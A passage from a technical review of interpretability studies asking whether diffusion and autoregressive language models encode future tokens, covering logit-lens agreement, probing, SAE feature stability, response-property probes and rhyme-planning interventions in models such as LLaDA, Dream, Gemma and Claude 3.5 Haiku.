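Zhou and colleagues don't give a value for masked positions halfway through, but the table allows a rough estimate. About half the positions are visible at step 64, and the researchers put agreement at visible positions above 80% from block 5 onwards. If it is between 80% and 100% at block 11, an overall agreement of 60.1% leaves between 20% and 40% for the masked half. (The 80% figure can't hold at every step. At step 127 the visible positions make up almost the whole text, yet overall agreement at block 5 is only 54.9%.)

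The 53.1% agreement at block 11 means that the token drawn at the last step was the model's first choice about half the time. Block 11 is MDLM's last layer, so the lens prediction there, with the full output stage applied, is the model's own top prediction. At the last step, the model draws the remaining tokens from that same prediction. The figure measures how sure MDLM is of a missing word when it can see nearly all the text on both sides and must fill in the word during that step.

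Zhou and colleagues write that MDLM progressively "plans" future tokens at masked positions, and they treat this as the reason attribute features fire there early. The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. At layer 7, MDLM's topic features complete half of their rise within the first 2% of the run, when about 98% of the text is still masked and token agreement must be close to its starting value. The masked positions may well hold information about the topic by then, but they can hold very little about individual words.

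### What the lens can miss

All the MDLM values above depend on the model's output stage, which normalises each vector and rescales it according to the noise level (how much of the text is masked). Agreement reached 87% with the full stage, but never exceeded about 8% when Zhou and colleagues skipped it and applied the output matrix directly.

They conclude that MDLM's vectors are essentially unreadable without the noise level. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the noise level, because the direct version also skips the normalisation. Running the full stage with the wrong noise level would separate the two effects. In SEDD, which differs from MDLM only in its loss, the direct version reaches 72%, so the loss probably explains the difference between the two models.

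The risk that the lens misses information also affects the comparison between small and large models:

| Model | Texts | Steps | Best agreement, direct lens | Best agreement overall | How agreement rises with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 200 | 128 | 8% | 87% | gradually, over all layers |
| SEDD | 200 | 256 | 72% | 86% | gradually, over all layers |
| Dream | 100 | 64 | 93% | 93% | sharply, from layer 22 of 28 |
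| LLaDA | 64 | 64 | 100% | 100% | sharply, from layer 26 of 32 |

In the small models, each layer adds a little to the prediction. In Dream and LLaDA, the lens recovers few final tokens until late in the network, when the share it recovers jumps. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a sharp phase transition and suggest that the earlier layers encode abstract meaning without determining a specific token.

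That may be true, but the large models may also encode much of the information about the token at layer 18, in a form that the output matrix can't read until layer 22 or 26. Training a separate readout for each layer would help distinguish these possibilities, since a trained readout can adapt to the format. Sentiment probes already reach 95.5% accuracy at layer 14 of LLaDA, long before the lens can recover the words, which shows that the middle layers hold plenty of information about the text.

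LLaDA's 100% is also less impressive than it sounds. If LLaDA always writes its top prediction, its last layer must match the tokens it is about to write.

Dream's agreement at visible positions peaks at 97.6% at step 32 and falls to 66.4% at step 63, so the lens gets worse at recovering words already in the text. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens because nearly complete texts are unlike those Dream was trained on. Another likely factor is that Dream's diffusion loss is computed only on masked tokens, so nothing in diffusion training keeps predictions for visible tokens accurate.

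### One pass over 128 blanks

The grid covers whole runs, in which the visible context grows. In *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) held the context fixed instead. They gave LLaDA-Instruct, a version of LLaDA trained to follow instructions, a question followed by 128 masks. They then ran the model once and recorded the three most probable tokens at each masked position.

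When one question asked whether brain cells can move over long distances, the model confidently predicted fitting words such as "Yes" and "brain" at the first three positions. Between roughly the 12th and the 29th position, its predictions became uncertain and shifted towards "the" and punctuation. Further out, it gave high probability to the end-of-text marker. The researchers found the same pattern, judged by eye, for 100 prompts from LIMA, a collection of example questions and answers.

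They explain the pattern with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $x_i$ be the token at a masked position and $x_O$ the visible tokens. As the mutual information between them approaches zero, the best prediction approaches the token's overall frequency:

$$p(x_i\mid x_O)\;\to\;p(x_i)$$

At a distant blank, "the" is then the safest guess.

The test shows that LLaDA doesn't have a draft of its answer laid out across the blanks after one pass, but the distant blanks may still contain information about the answer's content. Suppose a 100-word answer is certain to contain "neurons" five times, but nothing in the question determines where. A perfect predictor would give "neurons" a probability of 5% at each position, and "the" might get 6%. The top prediction would then be "the" everywhere, even though "neurons" is certain to appear. Reading one position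 at a time mixes up what the model will write with where it will write it. An attribute feature is less affected by this, which may be part of why topic appears at blanks so much earlier than words do.

### Answers that appear before the reasoning

If uncertainty about where content will appear hides information about what it will be, then fixing its position should make the content readable earlier. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that tests this in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, although their aim was to speed up generation by stopping once the answer has settled.

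In one experiment, researchers had LLaDA solve problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, in texts of 256 tokens. At each denoising step, they took the top prediction at every position and noted when the predicted tokens first matched the correct answer. They counted only runs whose final text contained the correct answer. They compared two orders of filling. In the low-confidence order, the model works through blocks of 32 positions and leaves the positions with the least confident predictions masked for longer. In the random order, the whole text is one block. They also ran each version with the word "Answer:" placed in the blank text to mark where the answer belongs.

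| Order of filling | "Answer:" in place | Matched by 25% of steps | Matched by 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence, blocks of 32 | no | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence, blocks of 32 | yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random, one block of 256 | no | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Random, one block of 256 | yes | 94.6% | – |

The most useful result here is that "Answer:" raises the share of matches after a quarter of the steps from 7.9% to 59.7%, even though the word contains nothing about the sum. Evidently, LLaDA could often work out the number when it had written at most about a quarter of its reasoning, but needed a cue for where to put it.

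Li and colleagues state in their abstract that up to 97% of GSM8K instances can be decoded correctly in half the steps, but the 97.2% covers only runs that used the random order and ended correctly. For the low-confidence order, the share is 24.2% of the runs that ended correctly. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K with full decoding is 77.1%, so that comes to about 19% of all the problems.

The two orders also leave different parts of the text visible at the halfway point. With blocks, the first 128 positions are full and the rest, which usually include the answer, are blank. With random filling, about half the positions are visible in every part of the text, including the later steps of the reasoning. The answer may already be visible too. A one-token answer has a 25% chance of being filled in after a quarter of the steps and a 50% chance after half. These chances are too low to account for a rate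 of 88.5%, but some of the "early" matches are tokens the model had already written. The block length changed along with the order, so the gap between the two orders in the table can't be attributed to order alone.

The top prediction can also change again after a first match. In one problem that the researchers plotted in full, the answer tokens changed much less often than the reasoning tokens and stabilised earlier. The correct answer became the top prediction at step 119, or at step 88 with "Answer:" in place. However, Chiu and Liu, whose probing study is discussed below, cite other work in which the model overwrote correct answers that had appeared midway through a run.

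Li and colleagues' stopping method, Prophet, gives a better idea of when answers settle, because it doesn't use the correct answer. At each step, it averages the gap between the two highest token scores over the answer region. Once this average exceeds a threshold, it fills all remaining blanks with their top predictions. The threshold falls from 7.5 in the first third of the run to 5.0 in the second and 2.5 in the last. On GSM8K, Prophet stopped LLaDA after about 160 of 256 steps on average and scored 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for full runs. Predictions therefore settle before the end, but the average stopping point is well past halfway.

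The runs that Li and colleagues left out, in which the model's final answer was wrong, would be a better test of anticipation. A correct answer follows from the question, so an early match may show only that the model can solve the problem. If the top prediction after a quarter of the steps also matched the wrong answers that the model went on to write, that would be stronger evidence that the model encodes information about its own coming text.

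### Features at a blank from one step to the next

The lens and the match counts both look at tokens. Wang and colleagues asked whether the features at a masked position stop changing before the model fills it. Their study, DLM-Scope, appeared in February 2026 and uses two measures. The first is stability before decoding. Let $A_k$ be the set of the strongest SAE features at a position, in one layer, at step $k$. While the position is masked, its stability is the overlap with the previous step:

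$$S_k=\frac{|A_k\cap A_{k-1}|}{|A_k\cup A_{k-1}|}$$

If each set has ten features and they share eight, the two sets together contain twelve different features, so $S_k=8/12\approx0.67$. A value of 1 means the set did not change.

The second measure is drift after decoding. If the model fills the position at step $k_i$ and the run has $K$ steps, drift is the average change from then on:

$$D=\frac{1}{K-k_i}\sum_{k=k_i+1}^{K}(1-S_k)$$

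The sum starts one step after the token appears, so it excludes the change from mask to word. It includes only the effect of other positions on the word, which is now fixed.

Wang and colleagues ran Dream on 800 GSM8K problems in 128 steps, one token per step, with three orders of filling:

| Order | Position filled next | Accuracy | Features before decoding | Features after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
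| Origin | a random one | 8% | change little from step to step | drift little |
| Top-k margin | largest gap between the two most probable tokens | 56% | change more early on, then settle | keep drifting in deep layers |
| Entropy | least spread-out prediction | 59% | change more early on, then settle | keep drifting in deep layers |

Features at a masked position can be stable even when the model has not worked out which token belongs there. The random order has the most stable features and by far the worst accuracy. A vector may change little because the model has settled on a token or because no useful information is reaching that position, and the overlap is high in both cases.

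Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could indicate how well a filling order works. The evidence is thin, as it covers only three orders, one model and one task. An order that leads to wrong answers 92% of the time also probably produces much worse reasoning, so the features may reflect the poor text rather than the order itself.

They also tracked only the strongest feature at each position. It stayed largely the same from step to step in all three orders, before and after decoding. They take this to mean that the dominant direction of meaning is already consistent. At masked positions, however, the strongest feature may be responding to the mask symbol, in which case it would remain the strongest until the token was decoded, whatever the token was. Neither measure compares the features with the word that the model eventually writes, so they show when a vector changes but not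 what it encodes.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, a paper from the ACL student research workshop, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained probes to predict whether a finished output would be correct, rather than which words it would contain.

They ran the instruction-following versions of LLaDA and Dream for 128 steps and saved the vectors at steps 0, 1, 4, 16, 32, 64 and 127. They divided the output into four equal regions and averaged the vectors within each. For each step, layer and region, they compressed the average to 64 numbers and trained a logistic regression probe on it. They tested the probes on outputs held out from training.

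The four tasks are structured data in JSON, GSM8K, short Python programs (MBPP) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC). The score is the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. In cells with two values, the first is for LLaDA and the second is for Dream.

| Task | Problems | Outputs correct | AUC at step 0 | Best AUC | AUC from Qwen, prompt only |
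|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 272 | 48.5%, 46.0% | 0.78, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 66.3%, 61.5% | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.82 | 0.69 |
| MBPP | 257 | 40.9%, 44.4% | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.76 |
| ARC | 1,172 | 78.2%, 74.5% | 0.67, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.71 | 0.67 |

At step 0 the output is entirely blank, yet the probes already do much better than chance. Chiu and Liu also probed Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, at the last token of the prompt, before it had generated any output. That probe predicted the diffusion models' success about as well on three of the four tasks (last column). The early signal therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than foresight. Any competent model can partly infer that difficulty from the question.

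A second check supports this. The researchers generated five versions of each JSON output with different random seeds and used the probe at step 1 to pick the most promising one. This did not improve accuracy (a gain of 0.0 percentage points). The probe distinguished hard problems from easy ones, but not good runs from bad ones on the same problem.

Later in the run, the AUC rises by 0.08 to 0.11 on the three tasks other than JSON. Chiu and Liu say that diffusion models "uniquely accumulate" this signal, and that a single autoregressive pass has nothing like it. Their comparison doesn't test that, because the Qwen probe saw only the prompt. A fair comparison would probe Qwen halfway through its answer. As more of the output becomes visible, the region averages include more actual words, and a probe can pick up signs of a mistake the model has already made. Chiu and Liu acknowledge that they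 can't separate the effect of diffusion from that of refining an answer in general.

They also contrast JSON, where the signal is nearly flat, with the other three tasks, where it builds up. The table shows this contrast for Dream, which gains 0.04 on JSON and 0.10 or 0.11 on the other tasks. For LLaDA, the gain on JSON (0.07) is almost the same as on the other tasks (0.08).

In LLaDA, the probe worked best at layers 22 to 28 of 33 (counting the input as a layer), except on MBPP, where the best layers ranged from 15 to 31. Dream's best layers were mostly 15 to 25 of 29, but on JSON they moved from layers 17–23 in the early steps to layers 4–7 from step 32 onwards. Chiu and Liu suggest that on simple structural tasks, Dream is not bound by the layer hierarchy it inherited from Qwen. Dream's results are also most fragile on JSON. Choosing the best layer on separate data lowered the JSON AUC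 by up to 0.07, and comparing only outputs of similar length lowered it from 0.84 to 0.75. The move to lower layers could partly be noise, or those layers could be encoding output length.

As a practical test, the researchers simulated stopping a run whenever a probe predicted failure with at least 80% confidence. Across tasks and models, the probes classified 66.5% to 79.6% of outputs correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome would be correct for 51.5% to 78.2% of outputs, and on ARC the probes were less than two percentage points more accurate than this baseline.

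### What training already explains

A masked diffusion model is trained to predict the token at a masked position, which is the token the lens is used to detect. Finding it in the last layer therefore mostly confirms that training worked. The last-layer vector of an autoregressive model likewise contains a prediction of the next token, and researchers don't usually count that as planning.

This objection applies to most of the evidence above, and fully to the 53.1% in MDLM's last layer and the words predicted confidently next to the prompt in Jin and colleagues' test. The early answers in GSM8K are more interesting, because LLaDA finds the number before it has written out the steps. But the question is visible throughout, and training rewards the model for working out as much as it can from whatever is visible. These results show how early and in which layers a prediction forms, but not that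 the model prepares one part of the text for the sake of another.

Information about other positions would be harder to explain as a direct result of the training loss. In "The striker scored □ □ goal", LLaDA's loss at position 5 directly rewards information about "late", the token at that position, but not about "a", the token at position 4. If a probe could read "a" from the vector at position 5, the result would resemble finding information about a distant token in an autoregressive model. This test would need a control, because "late" by itself makes "a" more likely than "an". The probe would have to outperform one that sees only the visible words and the prediction for position 5. Because Dream's predictions are shifted, a probe of that model would have to target a neighbour other than the one to the right.

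Coordination between masked positions would be an even stronger form of anticipation, but it may not work the way people usually assume. Jin and colleagues give the example of a training set with two equally common sentences, "He likes apple" and "I play tennis". When all three words are masked, the best prediction at each position gives each of the two possible words a 50% chance. If the model fills all three positions at once, there are eight equally likely results, and six of them are mixtures such as "I likes tennis". They also point to a case in LLaDA where the model gives "brain" a substantial probability at neighbouring positions, so filling them together can produce "brain brain".

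A model could avoid the mixtures by quietly choosing one sentence and leaning towards it at all three positions. Training punishes this. If the model gives 50% to each first word, its average loss there is $-\ln 0.5\approx0.69$. If it leans 90% towards "He", the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\ln 0.9-\tfrac12\ln 0.1\approx1.20$$

because half the training texts begin with "I" whatever the model has chosen. A choice could not survive inside the vectors anyway, since only tokens pass from one step to the next. Two runs with the same visible tokens have the same vectors at their blanks, even if one run goes on to produce "a late goal" and the other "an early goal".

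Blanks could still cooperate within a single pass. A blank in the middle of a maths solution could compute an intermediate result, and the answer blank could read it through attention. The first blank would then hold information that serves another position, which its own loss does not directly train it to do. Reading the vectors can't show this, because both blanks could have worked out the same thing separately from the question. Researchers have to alter the vector at one blank, or cut the attention between the two, and see whether the prediction at the other changes.

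## Finding future tokens in the activations of autoregressive models

When an autoregressive model has written only "The striker scored", researchers have to look for signs of "goal" in the activations at those words. The model also uses these activations to represent the existing text and predict the next token, so researchers have to rule out both explanations before concluding that the activations encode tokens further ahead.

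### Features that detect a token and features that promote one

A feature can respond to a token the model has read, or push the model towards a token it may write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call these input features and output features, and score every feature for both roles. They first apply the logit lens to each feature's direction, which gives a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most.

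For the input score, they gather up to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and take the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is this collection of tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in $\ell$:

$$S_{\mathrm{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation at that position. They then look up the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

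$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,\qquad S_{\mathrm{out}}=P_{\mathrm{after}}-P_{\mathrm{before}}$$

The rank has little effect on the score. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99% of its probability, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

A layer 8 feature has "primary" and its variants at the top of its list and mostly activates on those words. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. A layer 22 feature promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising the feature moderately makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

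Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the first half of the network, features tend to detect tokens, and in the last third they tend to promote them. Features in between score low on both measures.

A feature with a low output score can still affect the next token. When the researchers raised the "primary" feature very strongly, the model repeated "school", as though it had just read "primary". Later layers had turned the detected word into a prediction, but "school" isn't among the tokens the feature promotes directly, so the score doesn't include it.

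The terms "anticipatory encoding" and "reactive encoding" are used to compare masked positions with decoded ones, so they aren't equivalent to output and input features. In an autoregressive model, every position has both a visible token and a token to predict, so input and output features occur at the same position.

### Reading two or more tokens ahead

Any autoregressive model is trained, at a minimum, to promote the next token. The output score measures only this, because it covers the token directly after the prompt. Evidence of anticipation must therefore involve the token at position $t+2$ or later.

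The usual test trains a separate probe for each distance $n$. From the vector $v_t$, the probe predicts

$$\hat{x}_{t+n}=\arg\max_{y}\,\big(W_n v_t+b_n\big)_y$$

Researchers compare a probe's accuracy with that of a baseline that sees only the last word or the last few words, because the accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. For example, if the model has read "Madison Square Garden is located in", its vector may promote "New". A probe can then guess "York" two tokens ahead because "York" often follows "New" in the probe's training data, even if the model does not yet represent "York".

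*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this kind. It tested four ways of reading later tokens from a single vector in GPT-J-6B, an autoregressive model with 28 layers. One linear probe predicts the later token directly. Another predicts the final-layer vector at the later position, which the output matrix then converts into a token. The third method copies the vector into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, and lets GPT-J continue from there. The fourth does the same but replaces the wording of the prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the original continuation.

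They report results at layer 14 separately for short and long tokens. Weighting these by how common each kind is gives the following averages for the token two positions ahead:

| Method | Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram baseline | word-pair frequencies | 20.1% |
| Linear probe to the vocabulary | the vector | about 25% |
| Linear probe to the final-layer vector | the vector | about 25% |
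| Fixed prompt | the vector and the true next token | about 20% |
| Learned prompt | the vector and the true next token | about 49% |

The learned prompt produced the paper's main result of more than 48%. However, when GPT-J predicts "York" in this set-up, its input already includes "New", because the researchers add the intervening tokens. GPT-J captures much more about which words follow each other than a bigram model does, so the baseline of 20.1% is too weak for this method. A better control would use the same learned prompt with a vector from an unrelated text. The linear probes receive only the vector, and they exceed the baseline by about five percentage points.

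For multi-token names, the learned prompt's accuracy fell slowly with distance, from 44% at two tokens ahead to 42% at three and 37% at four. The intervening tokens were again visible, so at four tokens ahead GPT-J had already received three tokens of the continuation.

Predictable text also accounts for part of the result. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy two tokens ahead was 26% where GPT-J was least confident and 95% where it was most confident. The learned prompt worked best in the middle layers, while information about the next token was easiest to read in the last layer, so the two kinds of information don't seem to be stored in quite the same way.

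*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a stricter version of the distance test. Ma and Rui had three models, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, continue 1,200 ordinary text passages, and trained linear probes on the activations to predict later tokens. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies, whatever the model or layer. LLaDA's predictions at distant blanks similarly drifted towards "the".

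This failure doesn't rule out weak information at that distance, because a linear probe over a whole vocabulary has hundreds of millions of parameters and the researchers had roughly 100,000 positions to train it on. Still, the experiments on general text found no sign that the model encodes words far in advance.

Predicting future words better than a baseline of recent words is only limited evidence that a model encodes those words in advance. The vector at "scored" draws on the whole preceding text. If "penalty" appeared thirty words earlier, a probe on that vector may predict "goal" better than any baseline that sees only the last three words, because the vector carries the topic and the topic makes "goal" easy to guess.

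### Measuring the horizon with shared information

Another problem with probes is that their accuracy depends on how powerful they are and how much data they get. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measure how much the activations before generation have in common with the activations that later produce each token, which avoids training a probe for each property.

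They first train a compression network that replaces a large block of vectors with one code from a fixed set, then tries to rebuild the vectors from the code. One code, $Z_A$, stands for the vectors at all prompt positions, in every layer except the last. A second code, $Z_B$, stands for the final-layer vector that produces a particular generated token. Counting how often the codes occur together gives their mutual information, which the researchers divide by the largest value in the same experiment:

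$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},\qquad \mathrm{nMI}=\frac{I(Z_A;Z_B)}{I_{\max}}$$

If the mutual information is 0.50 for the first token and 0.10 for the eleventh, the normalised values are 1 and 0.2. The highest point is 1 in every experiment, so only the shape of the curve can be compared across tasks.

The researchers trained small models from scratch with the GPT-3 Small architecture. In one task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar whose rules mostly concern nearby tokens. The normalised value fell to about a fifth over the ten tokens after the first.

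In the other task, the prompt listed the edges of a graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt activations shared more information with the second node than with the first. On paths with four, the shared information stayed fairly high across all four instead of decaying steadily. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, where there is less uncertainty.

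The difference between the tasks is clear, but it may not reflect planning. The prompt contains the whole graph, so the prompt activations carry information about its edges. Even if a model worked out each node only when it reached it, its later activations would still depend on those edges. The measure would pick up this dependence whenever the compressed code preserved enough of the graph. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning.

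Their second test controls for this better. Each graph contains two correct paths and a decoy, and the researchers looked only at problems the model had solved. They compared the information that the prompt activations share with the unused correct path and with the decoy:

| Training | Path length | Accuracy | Unused path ÷ decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 nodes | 92% | 7.60 |
| Next token | 6 nodes | 60% | 1.45 |
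| Several tokens at once | 4 nodes | 88% | 6.29 |
| Several tokens at once | 6 nodes | 85% | 1.82 |

The ratio is above 1 in all four cases, although the model never writes the unused path. The activations before the first output token must therefore reflect some computation on the graph beyond storing its edges. The model could mark which edges lead to the goal and then follow any of them, so this result does not require it to compare two complete routes.

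### Properties of a whole answer

A vector may hold information about the answer as a whole without specifying its words. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at the prompt to predict properties of the answer before the model had written any of it. These properties were the answer's length, number of reasoning steps, confidence and factual consistency, the character a story would feature, and the option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question. The researchers conclude that models plan their responses.

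The difficulty of the question can explain much of this, as it did for the probes that predicted LLaDA's and Dream's success. A hard problem usually takes more steps, so a probe that detects difficulty will also predict length.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) repeated one of Dong and colleagues' experiments and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last position of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 (where 1 is perfect) at every layer but the first. It scored near 0.6 on two of the Qwen-3 models and below 0.5 on the others.

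The researchers then replaced the activations at that position, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had chosen its animal there, the other animal should have appeared in the output. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the original animal still appeared.

The intervention shows that the information the probe found had little influence on the choice. It doesn't fully rule out an earlier choice, because the original first sentence remained visible. The model could have reread it and chosen the same animal again, or stored its choice at several positions. But in "a small, curious fox", nothing before "fox" depends on the animal, so the model didn't need to choose early.

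### A rhyme word at the line break

A model has more reason to look ahead when it writes rhyming text, because the last word of a line has to match a sound from the line before, and the words leading up to it have to make sense with it. Rhyme is also unusually easy to find in activations. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports features for particular rhyme sounds in small models, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. A search for similar groups of features for program code and cooking found none. Much of the evidence therefore comes from rhyming text, which is an unusual type of text.

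In the best-known experiment, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers asked whether the model had chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It resembles an SAE, but its features reproduce what the feed-forward networks compute instead of rebuilding a vector. This let them trace which features contributed to an output and draw the connections as a graph. Tracing back from "rabbit" led them to the newline token between the two lines, where the model had not yet written any of the second line.

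Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. These rhyming-word features then contributed to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the next token, and also affected the words in between. When the model wrote "like", the rabbit features had activated features that typically precede comparisons.

When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the middle of the line changed so that it led towards "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green", one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. When they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

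These interventions address the main objection to probes, which is that a probe might find "rabbit" only because "grab it" is visible and the two rhyme. If that were so, suppressing the features at the newline would not change how the model builds its line.

However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some or that the model may not always plan. They tested different positions in only one poem. Adding a strong "green" feature shows that the model can write towards a word supplied to it, but not that it usually chooses one itself. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the original account gives no numerical steering strength, and that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result end to end because the model and transcoder are proprietary.

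### Writing towards a planned word

Hanna and Ameisen use the couplet result to define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. They consider a model to be planning only if it meets both conditions.

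Their simplest test looks only two tokens ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant", but it has to write the article before the noun. They tested 458 nouns, 105 of which take "an". The Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" nouns improved with model size, and the 14-billion-parameter model got over 80% of them right.

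In a related task, smaller models had to subtract animals from a group and choose between "is" and "are". They worked out the right number but wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so they don't simply lack the knowledge.

In the models that handle the article correctly, features for "accountant" are active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five when the model had failed made it much more likely. Multiplying random active features did not help.

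Hanna and Ameisen also considered the trivial explanation that the direction for "accountant" might overlap with the row for "an" in the output matrix. The feature would then promote "an" directly, without any planning. To test this, they changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including ones that promote the article.

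Another of their results somewhat weakens the case for planning. When they added the planning features in other contexts, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom the article that goes with it. The planned noun seems to affect the article only when the sentence already calls for one. Information about "accountant" also helps with the current prediction, so the test does not show that the model computes anything solely for a later token.

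Couplets require models to anticipate words further ahead, and the Qwen-3 models do less well on them. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which satisfies the first condition.

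To test the second, they removed the last word from each line the model had written under this intervention. If the model had prepared the line for the new rhyme, the remaining words should have made that rhyme easier to produce than the words of the original line did, but the difference was almost zero. When the model completed the altered lines without the intervention, it usually went back to the original rhyme.

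The connections between features suggest why. The models write most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of that line, some features signal the approaching line break. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the models retrieve the sound they have to match. Artificially strengthening these features made the models rhyme more than two words early.

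Models show some signs of planning over shorter spans. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features to ordinary story text sometimes made the model produce a suitable phrase as well as the word, and did so more often in larger models. But even with 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, remained coherent and adapted the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen claim in their title that planning emerges with scale. Their data support this for articles and verbs, but show at most a slight trend for whole lines of verse.

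### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

Ma and Rui extended the question to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on couplets to predict the rhyme word of the second line, which comes about eight tokens after the newline on average. Probes had failed at that distance in general text, but in couplets they did well at the newline and noticeably worse at the first words of the second line.

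A general build-up of context would not produce this pattern, since the later positions have seen more text. However, the newline directly follows the word that sets the rhyme, so if that position attends strongly to "fright", a probe can learn that "night" is a likely partner. Ma and Rui recognise this and use activation patching to test whether the model uses the information.

They ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied the newline vector from one run into the other, one layer at a time. If the model reads the rhyme from the newline, the second line should switch to the other rhyme. They repeated the test with the vector at the last word of the first line.

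| Model | Rhyme readable at the newline | Highest rate of switching, newline patched | Last word patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | yes | 63%, at layer 33 | works in early layers, drops sharply around layer 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | near zero | works at all layers |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | near zero | works at all layers |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the information at the newline, although all three models would have seemed to plan there if judged by the probes alone. In Qwen and Llama, the probes can read a copy of the information at the newline, but it has almost no effect, and the models continue to rely on the last word of the first line.

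The Gemma result comes from five pairs of lines, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, but Ma and Rui also found part of the mechanism. Attention in each layer is split among units called heads. Replacing the output of any single head at the newline had no measurable effect, but replacing the outputs of five heads that attend from the newline to the last word together changed the rhyme in 46% of cases. A stricter test, which transferred only what those heads take from the last word, changed the rhyme in 57%.

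These heads carry the sound of the rhyme to a new position. The test counts any word with the other rhyme, so it doesn't show that Gemma has picked a particular word by then, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have done with "rabbit". It also doesn't show that the rest of the line leads up to that word. This is evidence for at most the first condition in Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

*What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar difference between model families using SAE features. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it, but not on the newline after the second line, where the model no longer needs a rhyme. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding feature responds to the words but does not distinguish between the two newlines. Steering the rhyme from the newline worked in the Gemma model but not in the Llama model.

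Jacopin, in a paper published in September 2026, made the most thorough search for a plan that failed to find one. He tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, first by adding features for a new rhyme word at each position. The effect appeared next to the word being predicted and never at the newline. Random features also had their strongest effects next to the output, although these were much weaker. Steering may therefore work best at a position only because it has a short path to the output, so the best position for steering is weak evidence of where a model makes its choice.

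Most of these prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also had the models write the whole line. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, adding a word such as "around" at the newline made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line usually still ended as it would have without the intervention. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

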